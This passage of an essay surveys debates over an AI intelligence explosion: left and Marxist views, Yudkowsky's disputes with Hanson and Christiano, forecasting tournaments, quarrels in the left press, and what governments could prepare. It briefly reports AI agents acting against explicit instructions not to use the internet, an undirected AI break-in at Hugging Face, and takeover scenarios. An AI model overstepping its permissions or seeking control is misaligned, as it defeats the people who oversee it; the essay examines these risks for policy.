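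*Inhuman Power*, which Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff published the same year, shows that a Marxist can oppose left accelerationism and still take AGI seriously. They object to the assumption that the left can simply take over capitalist technology and use it for other ends. They argue that companies develop AI to control workers and employ fewer of them, and that these aims shape the technology itself. If they are right, changing who owns an AI system may not be enough to change how it affects the people who work with it.

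Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors then ask what AGI would mean for Marx's theory of capitalism. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while machines pass on the value that went into making them. On that view, capitalism can never do without workers, however much it automates. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors argue that a machine with general intelligence might fill the role Marx reserved for human workers, so capitalism could in principle continue without people. This is close to Land's vision, but they want to prevent it.

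Most economists reject Marx's theory of value, but the practical danger doesn't depend on it. If a company can buy intellectual work from a machine for less than a person needs to live on, it has little reason to employ the person. *Inhuman Power* doesn't estimate how soon AGI will come or how quickly it could improve itself, so it doesn't directly support the case for an intelligence explosion. But it suggests that the left accelerationists' scepticism about AGI doesn't come from their Marxism.

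### What Srnicek has changed his mind about

In 2017 Srnicek told Gureev that an AI takeover was not really the issue, and that the "more real threat" was a few companies using AI to monopolise economic and political power. He also found it self-centred to assume that a superhuman AI would care enough about people to wipe them out. That is a poor reason for reassurance, because an AI could wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing another goal, without caring about them at all.

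In the 2026 interview he was still worried about monopoly, but he described AI very differently. He called it a transformative technology that is here to stay, and said programmers had changed their entire way of working within a few months. Asked about AI safety, he admitted that its association with a particular crowd had long put him off on "political and aesthetic levels". That explains why he paid little attention to the arguments, but it isn't an objection to any of them.

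He still doubts that superhuman AI will take over the world. He told The Blockchain Socialist that such fears depend on assumptions about AGI that are unlikely to hold in practice. He didn't say which assumptions, so it is hard to tell whether he doubts that AI will have its own goals, that it can improve itself, or that it could defeat human resistance. He also thinks AI will change the economy more slowly than expected by those who warn of a "permanent underclass", a large group whose work nobody needs any more. He said the left's task is to prevent such a class from forming, while many people in the industry are trying to make enough money to stay out of it.

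His views on weapons, however, are close to those of the people whose company he avoided. He considers it entirely possible that AI will help somebody shut down critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon that threatens large groups of people, perhaps all of humanity. He expects the biological danger to become prominent within a year or two. He wants international supervision but thinks present politics is very far from providing it, and he doesn't trust company heads such as Amodei to manage the risk alone.

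These fears conflict with Srnicek's own proposal to limit the largest companies' prices and power through a shared collection of open models that any country or user can run. Anyone could try to use an open model to design a virus, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. Srnicek acknowledged that he had no easy answer. An intelligence explosion would make the conflict worse, because models with dangerous abilities would arrive sooner and society would have less time to build defences before open versions caught up.

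He also rejects bans on AI as "political non-starters", because rival companies and countries would have to agree to them. He values protests against data centres mainly because they help towns demand tax revenue, a local grid upgrade and a guarantee that electricity prices will not rise. This view is sensible if AI progress stays gradual. But if a few companies were about to automate their own research, the towns' bargaining power could matter much more, because it affects where and how quickly those companies can add chips.

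"Dismissal" fairly describes Srnicek's attitude to machine takeover in 2017, and partly describes his attitude in 2026, when he rejected the idea without explaining why. He does not dismiss AI as a whole or the catastrophic risks from its misuse. The word is also too simple for the 2013 manifesto, in which Williams and Srnicek argued, with good reason, against Land's belief that capitalism would produce a singularity unaided and that people should let it. But the idea that AI could speed up AI research doesn't depend on Land's views, and left accelerationists have mostly neglected it. Srnicek himself gave a reason to examine it when he warned that the left has no real chance of changing where the technology goes if it stays out of the conversation about AI.

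## How rationalists and effective altruists argue compared with other circles

Srnicek avoided AI safety for years partly because he disliked the rationalists and effective altruists who discussed it. They argue in an unusual way, estimating the probability that the world will end, writing scenarios with dates and continuing the same dispute in public for years. Economists, AI researchers and technology critics argue differently, and some of their disagreements with rationalists and effective altruists are about what makes an argument good. The table simplifies these differences, since many people belong to more than one circle.

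| Circle | Main evidence | How it expresses uncertainty | Where it argues | Mistake it most wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists and effective altruists | Mechanisms, trends and informed judgement | Probabilities and dates | Forums, blogs, podcasts | Missing a disaster that can happen only once |
| Economists | Growth models with estimated inputs | Results under stated assumptions | Working papers, journals | Taking an impressive technology for rapid growth |
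| Researchers at AI companies | Experience with new models | Expected milestones | Internal discussions, company reports | Underestimating progress again |
| Academic AI researchers | Experiments that others can check | Lists of unsolved problems | Conferences, journals | Believing another round of inflated promises |
| Technology critics | Documented harms | Mostly in words | Journals, magazines, newsletters | Doing the companies' advertising for them |

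### Percentages

The rationalists' best-known explicit probability is "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. The technology journalist Brian Merchant reports in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that figures of 10% to 25% are common among AI engineers and start-up founders. Yudkowsky gives 99.5% and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more than 95%, according to Konstantinou's review of the book, *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. In *It's time to come to grips with AI* (January 2025), the political forecaster Nate Silver described 5% to 10% as the expert consensus.

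Numerical forecasts can be checked against what happens. Someone who calls a danger "real" or "overblown", or predicts only "rapid progress", can keep saying so indefinitely without having to revise anything, but a forecaster who gives many events a 20% chance should see about a fifth of them happen. The AI Futures Project revised its dates so sharply in November partly because its own model had given the result METR reported a probability below 4%.

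P(doom) has little of this advantage, because nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true. People also use the term for different events. Silver includes a dystopia, Amodei's often-quoted 25% is for things going "really, really badly", and Yudkowsky means that everybody dies. The numbers can also be more precise than the evidence justifies. To move from 95% to 99.5%, a person needs evidence that is about ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't, and it is hard to imagine what that evidence would be.

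The exact figure still matters in politics. Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, points out that a p(doom) near 100% could justify almost anything, including total surveillance. He is not a rationalist and rejects their hopes for a posthuman future, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he responds to its argument directly. He thinks they wrongly infer that an AI would seek as much power as possible from the claim that it would seek some. He writes that wanting to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city. He may be underestimating how much power an AI with a very ambitious goal would seek, but a rationalist and a literary critic can discuss his objection on equal terms.

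### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Rationalists have argued over the intelligence explosion since their movement began, though outsiders often assume they agree about it. From June to December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he thought many people would make many inventions over decades or centuries, each helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought that one project might improve its AI so fast that it left everyone else behind, an event the two called "foom".

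Their main disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. If it is mostly a huge collection of separate skills and facts, no single project can produce them all, so each has to trade with others and the gains spread. If a few general insights account for most of it, the first project to find them could get far ahead of the others. The dispute was therefore as much about concentration of power as about speed. The motion for a live debate in June 2011 stated that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did.

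The trading firm Jane Street hosted that debate. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put the word "won" in quotation marks when he reported this (Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*) and added that contrarians usually win such contests. The totals support his modesty, since both men lost votes, Yudkowsky 13 and Hanson 7. Some of the audience seem to have become undecided or left before the second vote.

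LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* notes that Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected exchange runs to more than 700 pages. Near the end of the 2008 posts, Hanson has a chapter called "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky has one called "What I Think, If Not Why". Few academic fields would publish such a long disagreement that resolved so little. But the length let readers see where each man's case depended on an assumption, and later models of the feedback loop address several points the two could only argue about in words.

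### Yudkowsky against Christiano

The second long dispute was with Paul Christiano, who agrees with Yudkowsky that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted a slow take-off, by which he meant that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this slow take-off would bring the fastest growth in history, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

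He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. A slower take-off thus means faster progress in the years before it, because weaker systems will already be changing the economy. Yudkowsky replied in a series of conversations in late 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of part of the exchange, calls the two positions gradualism and catastrophism. Gradualists expect continuous progress without sharp jumps, while catastrophists expect something like a phase transition, as when water freezes, around the point of human-level AGI. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would take off, but less sure how far below that level take-off could begin.

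Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a near-term event on which they disagreed enough to bet, and eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it. Since Yudkowsky had thought the result about twice as likely, a neutral observer should double the odds that his general picture is the better one, for example from even odds to two to one, or about 67%. That is a meaningful update but a small one for such a long argument, and a sudden jump in mathematics is only loosely connected to sudden jumps in other fields.

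METR's findings at Anthropic fit Christiano's view somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. AI roughly doubled the pace of research while people still directed it, the kind of partial acceleration Christiano expected first. The findings don't refute Yudkowsky, because his threshold may still lie ahead. Gradualism also doesn't imply that danger is far off. Christiano himself said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

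Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he was wrong on one point, writing that deep learning had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part in the 2021 conversations, had a broader complaint. He thought Yudkowsky tended to reason from a single powerful abstraction, first self-improvement and later the pursuit of goals, without allowing for how messy such abstractions become in practice. Many academics would say the same, but Ngo was someone Yudkowsky regularly debated.

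### Shared money and shared assumptions

A community can disagree in public and still miss errors that all its members make. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how fast AI will advance, but all three started from the belief that machines will one day do nearly all intellectual work, and for years they discussed that belief mostly with people who shared it.

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined this culture in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group whose members share ways of deciding what is true, that works in four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They say these activities reinforce one another. A student may read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that ranks it among the world's most important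 problems, and then enter a competition that rewards work on it. The same circle of donors may have funded every stage. Members later move into companies, universities and government, where their agreement can look like the independent judgement of several institutions.

The network was once small. Konstantinou recounts that Yudkowsky, who wanted to prevent a disastrous AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in Thiel's house in 2010. Thiel, who also helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute, then put $2.25 million into DeepMind, which helped one of the leading AI developers get started.

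Ahmed and her colleagues' criticism is a good reason to be careful about treating agreement as evidence. If twenty people give an explosion a 30% chance and all of them learned the subject from the same three blogs, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty separate opinions. The criticism is a weaker reason to reject a particular argument, and it applies to other circles too, since university departments also train, fund and promote people who think alike. The AI safety network differs in that it is young and depends on a few donors, and it has had less time to employ critics of its own views.

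### What economists ask for

Economists tend to respond to a story about self-improving machines by asking for a production function, an equation that shows how output depends on inputs such as labour, equipment and ideas. Hanson already took something like this approach in the 2008 debate, and most of the estimates of r come from models that economists devised.

Such models can give very different answers. The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu published a well-known low estimate in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" in 2024. He calculated that over ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the work in the economy, measured by its value, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% for the whole decade. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating software research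 and a small part of the rest of the economy leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

The gap comes mainly from what each model includes. Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as a way to do existing tasks more cheaply and leaves out AI that speeds up research, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. Because the calculation excludes this feedback loop, his 0.66% is not evidence that the loop is weak. Likewise, a model that assumes full automation of research is not evidence that full automation is near. The economists' main contribution is to put the disputed assumption in an equation, where a reader can find it and look for data on it, which is harder with a scenario.

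### What AI researchers think

The interviews by Field and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how AI researchers reason about the subject. The 25 participants included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics, from doctoral students to professors. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do. The interviewers also asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted.

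Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common doubt, raised in eleven interviews, was a shortage of computing power. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

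Participants also described social pressure on both sides. One academic said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another participant mentioned fear of losing funding. Managers at the companies encourage such conversations. A former researcher at one of them said people there had seen a series of objections turn out to be false. Participants also said that believers tend to move to the companies, and that companies have a motive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. So neither group's majority opinion reflects the evidence alone.

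Field and colleagues asked what would change people's minds, and people gave their answers in 22 interviews. A professor in China said it would take a model that writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. AI has since far exceeded that, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check every line. A doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new training method and show that it works on a large model, and expected this within one or two years. These answers are useful because people gave them before the events of 2026 and cannot easily adjust them afterwards.

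The study has weaknesses common to interview studies. A single author developed the categories, and Claude sorted the participants into some of them. A programme that trains AI safety researchers paid for the work, and ten participants came through recommendations and personal connections, an example of the overlap that Ahmed and her colleagues describe. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but not of how many researchers hold each view.

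For "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. But the survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the date for even odds was 2116. An occupation is only a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference must come largely from the wording.

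So rationalists are not the only people who give precise numbers based on thin data. The survey also predates the models that proved famous theorems. Its forecast had already moved by 13 years in one year, so it has probably moved again since.

### Forecasters who would not converge

If the circles differ mainly because they have read different arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, many of whom studied AI or other threats to humanity, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists known for unusually accurate predictions about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then spent months in teams reading one another's reasons, with prizes for good arguments.

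By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Discussion had hardly narrowed the gap. The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a longer exchange, which it described in a 2024 report on the causes of the disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

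The two groups understood each other. Both expected AI to change the world a great deal in the long run, and they gave fairly similar probabilities of a very bad outcome within a thousand years. They disagreed about how fast the change would happen and how strong an argument must be to overturn the assumption that the world will go on much as before. Sceptics thought a claim so far outside past experience needed far more support, while worried participants thought past experience was a poor guide to a new kind of mind. Reading more arguments doesn't settle this disagreement, because the two sides weigh arguments differently.

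Results can settle some of this disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both estimates were much too low, and the superforecasters' was worse. A good record in forecasting politics evidently doesn't carry over to AI automatically. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction less weight than their reputation suggests, though it doesn't show that the experts are right about that risk, which depends on much more than the speed of progress.

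### Critics who start from documented harm

Technology critics seldom take part in such tournaments, and many would see little point in them. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, a summary of an article in the American socialist magazine, describes a community of "AI ethics" researchers who worry less about machines escaping control than about people trusting biased and unreliable systems with too much. These researchers start with a case, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified women, find out who built it and whom it harmed, and propose a remedy such as an audit or a liability rule.

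Documenting harm produces evidence that a court can use, and it doesn't require anyone to guess a probability. But an unprecedented event has no past cases to document, so a critic who accepts only documented harm will learn of an intelligence explosion after it has started. Well-argued scenarios can address such an event in advance, but a forecaster who relies on them can be wrong for decades without any case to correct the error.

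Critics also worry that their own criticism can help sell the technology. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that does this by exaggerating a technology's power. Anyone who accepts this idea has a reason to avoid even discussing whether superintelligence is possible. That helps explain a quarrel that broke out on the left in early 2026.

### Kagan-Kans's charge

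In an article for Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to think seriously about AI. He quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and argued that all four had settled on the view that a language model is a kind of autocomplete. He noted that such descriptions rely heavily on the words "just", "simply" and "only", and compared them with the argument that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere and so can't matter. In both cases, he wrote, people treat a description of a mechanism as proof that its effects are small.

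Kagan-Kans traced the view to universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. This left academics more sceptical on average. Mowshowitz added that peer review is so slow that academic papers describe models a generation or two old. The left listens to professors and distrusts companies, so it hears mostly from the sceptics. Kagan-Kans thought the same split had probably made industry too optimistic.

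Participants interviewed by Field and colleagues described believers leaving for the companies, which supports this explanation. But we can't tell from the explanation which group is right.

He supported some of the harms he claimed better than others. He quoted Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who argued that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for debating it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that the left was missing a chance to improve public services. In a survey of American political consultants, 44% of Republicans used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democrats, but this might reflect the kind of work they do more than their opinions about language models. His best example was *n+1*'s prediction in autumn 2025 that AI's pace of improvement "will stall", made only weeks before three much stronger models appeared. A movement that expects AI to fail by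 itself has little reason to prepare laws in case it succeeds.

However, one sentence from each of four magazines is a small sample of the left. A historian who commented on the article wrote that humanities scholars worry mainly about what AI does to students who use it before they have learned to think for themselves, which has little to do with whether it works. The *Jacobin* cover story had already made the same charge, that the left by and large wasn't seriously engaging with AI.

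### Merchant and Bracy

Merchant answered in his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cited polls showing Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns against data centres, state laws, and the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, which were partly intended to limit its use. Much of this opposition draws on left-wing arguments about labour, energy and the unpaid use of artists' work. He suspected that those who call the left ignorant really want to change the terms of the debate.

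Later events partly bear him out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. Merchant (2026), who welcomed the results, reports in *A generative election* that voters decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres against the industry in November. But the Annenberg survey also found that broader views of AI had stayed stable. The left also had help in the elections, where AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million against $27.9 million by the technology industry's allies, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*.

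Merchant and Kagan-Kans were also answering different questions. A town can reject a data centre over electricity bills without having a view on whether AI will soon do AI research. Winning that vote shows that the left can organise people, which Kagan-Kans hadn't denied, but not whether left-wing magazines understand what AI can do.

Merchant told the Carnegie Endowment that he wouldn't go so far as to call AI useless, and that it can plainly write code. In September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Merchant told worried readers that it would not. He argued that AI systems do harm because people have programmed and directed them to. This fits surveillance and automated target lists well, but it fits the break-in at Hugging Face poorly. People were still responsible for the break-in, but they hadn't directed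 it. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents acted against explicit instructions not to use the internet.

Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, takes a position between the two. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, so she knows firsthand that the left is not idle. She finds Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sides with the critics, because anyone who works on AI policy on the left "has to admit" that the dismissive view is widespread. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, since AI is already changing society enough to require a programme. She also thinks the left lacks a story that ordinary people can feel. It speaks of "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives such as Steve Bannon talk about children, work and the soul.

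Bracy is right that a law on automated firing makes sense whether or not AGI is near. But for some other decisions, the left needs a view on how fast AI will improve. The case for banning superintelligence depends on whether anyone can build it and how soon, and a union planning for ten years of bargaining needs to know whether AI will leave it that much time.

In *The left need sharper AI politics*, the conservative columnist Ross Douthat raised one such decision, which is whether the left should defend human jobs if AI does much of the work, or accept the loss and demand a share of the income. He described the left's current position as "irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme", though he was glad that many progressives dismissed AI out of a conviction that people are special.

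### Politicians and a changing press

Left-wing politicians moved faster than the magazines. In the spring, *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* (Hayward, 2026) called Senator Sanders a rarity among progressives for grappling with how AI would change society. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reported that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez treated human-level AI as a near-term possibility. The two proposed halting data centre construction until Congress had made AI safe and shared out its gains.

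Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* found Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill vague because it never defined "safe". It also noted that Sanders spoke at length about the risk to human existence, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration raids and electricity prices. Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence.

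By then the left's press had become less uniform than Kagan-Kans had found it. The writer Richard Seymour still called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", and the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson reasonably asked how AI was supposed to kill everyone. But *Jacobin* published a long reply to such dismissals, in which Leigh Phillips pointed out that the wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf is real. *The New Republic*, one of the four magazines Kagan-Kans had criticised, published *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, which reported scientists' fears of extinction without mockery and described Barack Obama privately urging Democrats to take up the subject.

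The contrast with the right had faded too. Kagan-Kans had thought conservatives were more alert to the danger, but the same article in *The New Republic* says that President Trump flatly dismissed it. Andrew Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI* in *The American Conservative*, warned fellow conservatives not to let polarisation interfere with careful thinking.

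## The costs of dismissing the scenario and of wrongly believing it

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion for years without agreeing, and months of discussion hardly changed the forecasters' views in the 2022 tournament. A legislator who has to vote on an AI bill can't wait for them to agree. The probability of an explosion doesn't by itself determine whether the bill is worth passing. That also depends on how much harm an explosion would do, how much of that harm the bill could prevent, how much the bill would cost, and what other harm it would do, including if no explosion comes.

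### When preparation is worth its cost

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that preparing for an intelligence explosion costs 10 units, that an explosion would cause a loss of 10,000 units if nobody prepared, and that preparation would cut this loss by 1%, or 100 units. If the chance of an explosion is p, the expected saving is 100 × p units, which is more than the cost when p is above 10%. If preparation cut the loss by 5%, or 500 units, the threshold would fall to 2%.

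| Share of the loss prevented | Units saved if an explosion comes | Break-even chance if preparation costs 10 | Break-even chance if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% | Never pays |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 500 | 2% | 6% |

In the top row, preparation would waste money even if an explosion were certain, because it costs 10 units and saves only 5. Someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance should support a measure that costs 10 units and prevents 5% of the loss, but oppose one that costs the same and prevents 1%. So people who agree about the probability can still disagree about a bill if they expect it to prevent different shares of the loss.

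The example simplifies a good deal. Some intelligence explosions might go well, so the 10,000 units have to be an average over good and bad outcomes. A measure that slows AI may also delay new medicines, and that delay should count against the measure.

### Pascal's mugging

A common objection is that one can justify anything by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't rule it out completely. So the mugger keeps raising the reward, until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. If Pascal follows the arithmetic, he has to hand over his money to anyone who promises a large enough reward.

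The trick works because the probability is too small for any evidence to bear on it, while the mugger can make the reward as large as he likes. In the example above, a one-in-a-billion chance would justify a measure that prevents 1% of the loss only if the loss exceeded a trillion units. The decision would depend entirely on how terrible a disaster somebody could describe. At a chance just above 10%, the original loss of 10,000 units is enough to justify the measure.

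The probabilities that people give for an intelligence explosion are far higher than one in a billion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and his colleague Moorhouse, calls one more likely than not this century. A reader who thinks that figure is ten times too high would still put the chance at about 5%. People can also revise these estimates in light of evidence, as the AI Futures Project has done in both directions, whereas Pascal could learn little about the mugger before the next day. The objection does apply to some longtermist arguments, such as the calculation from Bostrom's institute about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

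### Why waiting for proof is expensive

Someone who accepts all this may still prefer to wait for better evidence, which makes sense when the evidence will come early enough to use. A city can wait for the weather forecast before it cancels a concert, but a sea wall takes so long to build that work has to start before a flood is forecast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preparing for an explosion is more like building the wall, because AI would speed up technology more than it would speed up people or parliaments. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States would drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote of the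 real crisis that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

This thought experiment illustrates what a tenfold acceleration would be like, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. If one does, regulation could come too late. On the figures Chan and colleagues use, fully automated research could become ten times faster in about 17 months. A government that needed two years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it would not be ready by then, even if it started on the first day.

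Another reason to wait is that a friendly superintelligence could solve the remaining problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is sometimes right. AI may soon make today's manual searches for new drugs pointless, for example. But some dangers could come before superintelligence. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and that group would then also control any later AI.

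Some agreements are also possible only before an intelligence explosion. While neither the United States nor China knows who will be ahead, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and wealth to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. Their argument assumes that the winner would keep its promise, which they admit is hard to ensure.

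### What governments could do in advance

Chan and colleagues turn this argument into three aims for governments. The group of 22 includes Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of current AI methods, but also employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who therefore have an interest in how governments regulate those companies.

The most urgent aim is to see what is happening inside the companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else can. AI could therefore take over much of the research at a company before outsiders noticed. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't say what companies have to report. They propose standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and what has gone wrong. Companies would also report how they divide their research spending among people, chips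 for experiments, and chips that run AI researchers. Economists need that breakdown to estimate r. Governments could also place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Voluntary access may not be enough, since Anthropic could remove evidence from the report on METR's investigation.

Governments would also need ways to steer an intelligence explosion. They could limit how much a system's abilities may increase in a given period, or require companies to test automated researchers on networks disconnected from the internet. They could prepare to halt particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the rest. If rival countries agreed to slow down, each would need a way to check that the others were complying, and the technology for those checks would have to exist before the treaty was made.

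Their remaining aim is to have plans ready for mass unemployment, an international crisis or a loss of control over AI. For example, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine very quickly. The virus would then spread by itself, but people would have to manufacture, ship and inject the vaccine, so designing it faster would do little good without a factory to make it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could then prepare strict measures without imposing them, so a mistaken forecast would do much less harm. But the trigger would need a better metric of automation than those available. A threshold based on the share of code that AI writes would already have been met at Anthropic by May 2026, when people still directed the research.

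### Measures that pay off without an explosion

Some preparations would be worth having even if r turned out to be well below 1, and others would be nearly useless.

| Measure | Use if no explosion comes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on how much research AI does | Better forecasts of jobs and security risks, and evidence if the alarm is false | Companies may learn to make the figures look good |
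| Inspectors inside AI companies | A chance to catch incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face | Inspectors may become too friendly with the company |
| Vaccine factories and computer security | Protection from natural epidemics and ordinary hackers | Expense |
| Training civil servants to use AI | Better public services | Mistakes and leaks of private data |
| Power to halt research in data centres | Very little | A government could use it to favour one company |
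| International limits on AI progress | Some protection from gradual risks | Delayed medicines and other benefits |

The first four are easy to defend to a sceptic. The last two have the largest downsides if no explosion happens, so a government needs a view on how likely one is to decide on them.

Many of these measures would also help if AI changed the world more slowly. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, describes a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years as the alternative to a quick software explosion. Companies would use income from AI to buy more chips, which would let them run more and better AI and earn more income. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this chip loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop, partly because companies' revenues have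 been growing faster than their computing power. A slower acceleration would give people more time, but they would still need inspectors, vaccines and some way to share the gains.

### What a false belief could cost

If people wrongly expect an explosion, they may start an unnecessary race. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival whose small lead in AI seems about to become decisive. The state would have the same motive even if its belief about the lead were wrong. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, since it began largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb that Germany never came close to building.

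Even a cautious plan can look like a race to a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading power could build a big lead and then use it to slow down during the most dangerous period, and that it should promise to share the benefits. But a rival sees only the growing lead and has little reason to trust the promise. Vinge thought competition made it pointless to forbid superhuman machines, and anyone who believes this will find it easy to justify building them first.

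The same belief can justify secrecy and concentrated power. A government that thinks one laboratory's research could decide the fate of the world has an excuse to classify the research, keep critics out and merge competing projects into one. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a single project would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, but say it could leave a few people with far too much power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Secrecy also makes a false belief harder to correct, because the data that could disprove it would be among the first things hidden.

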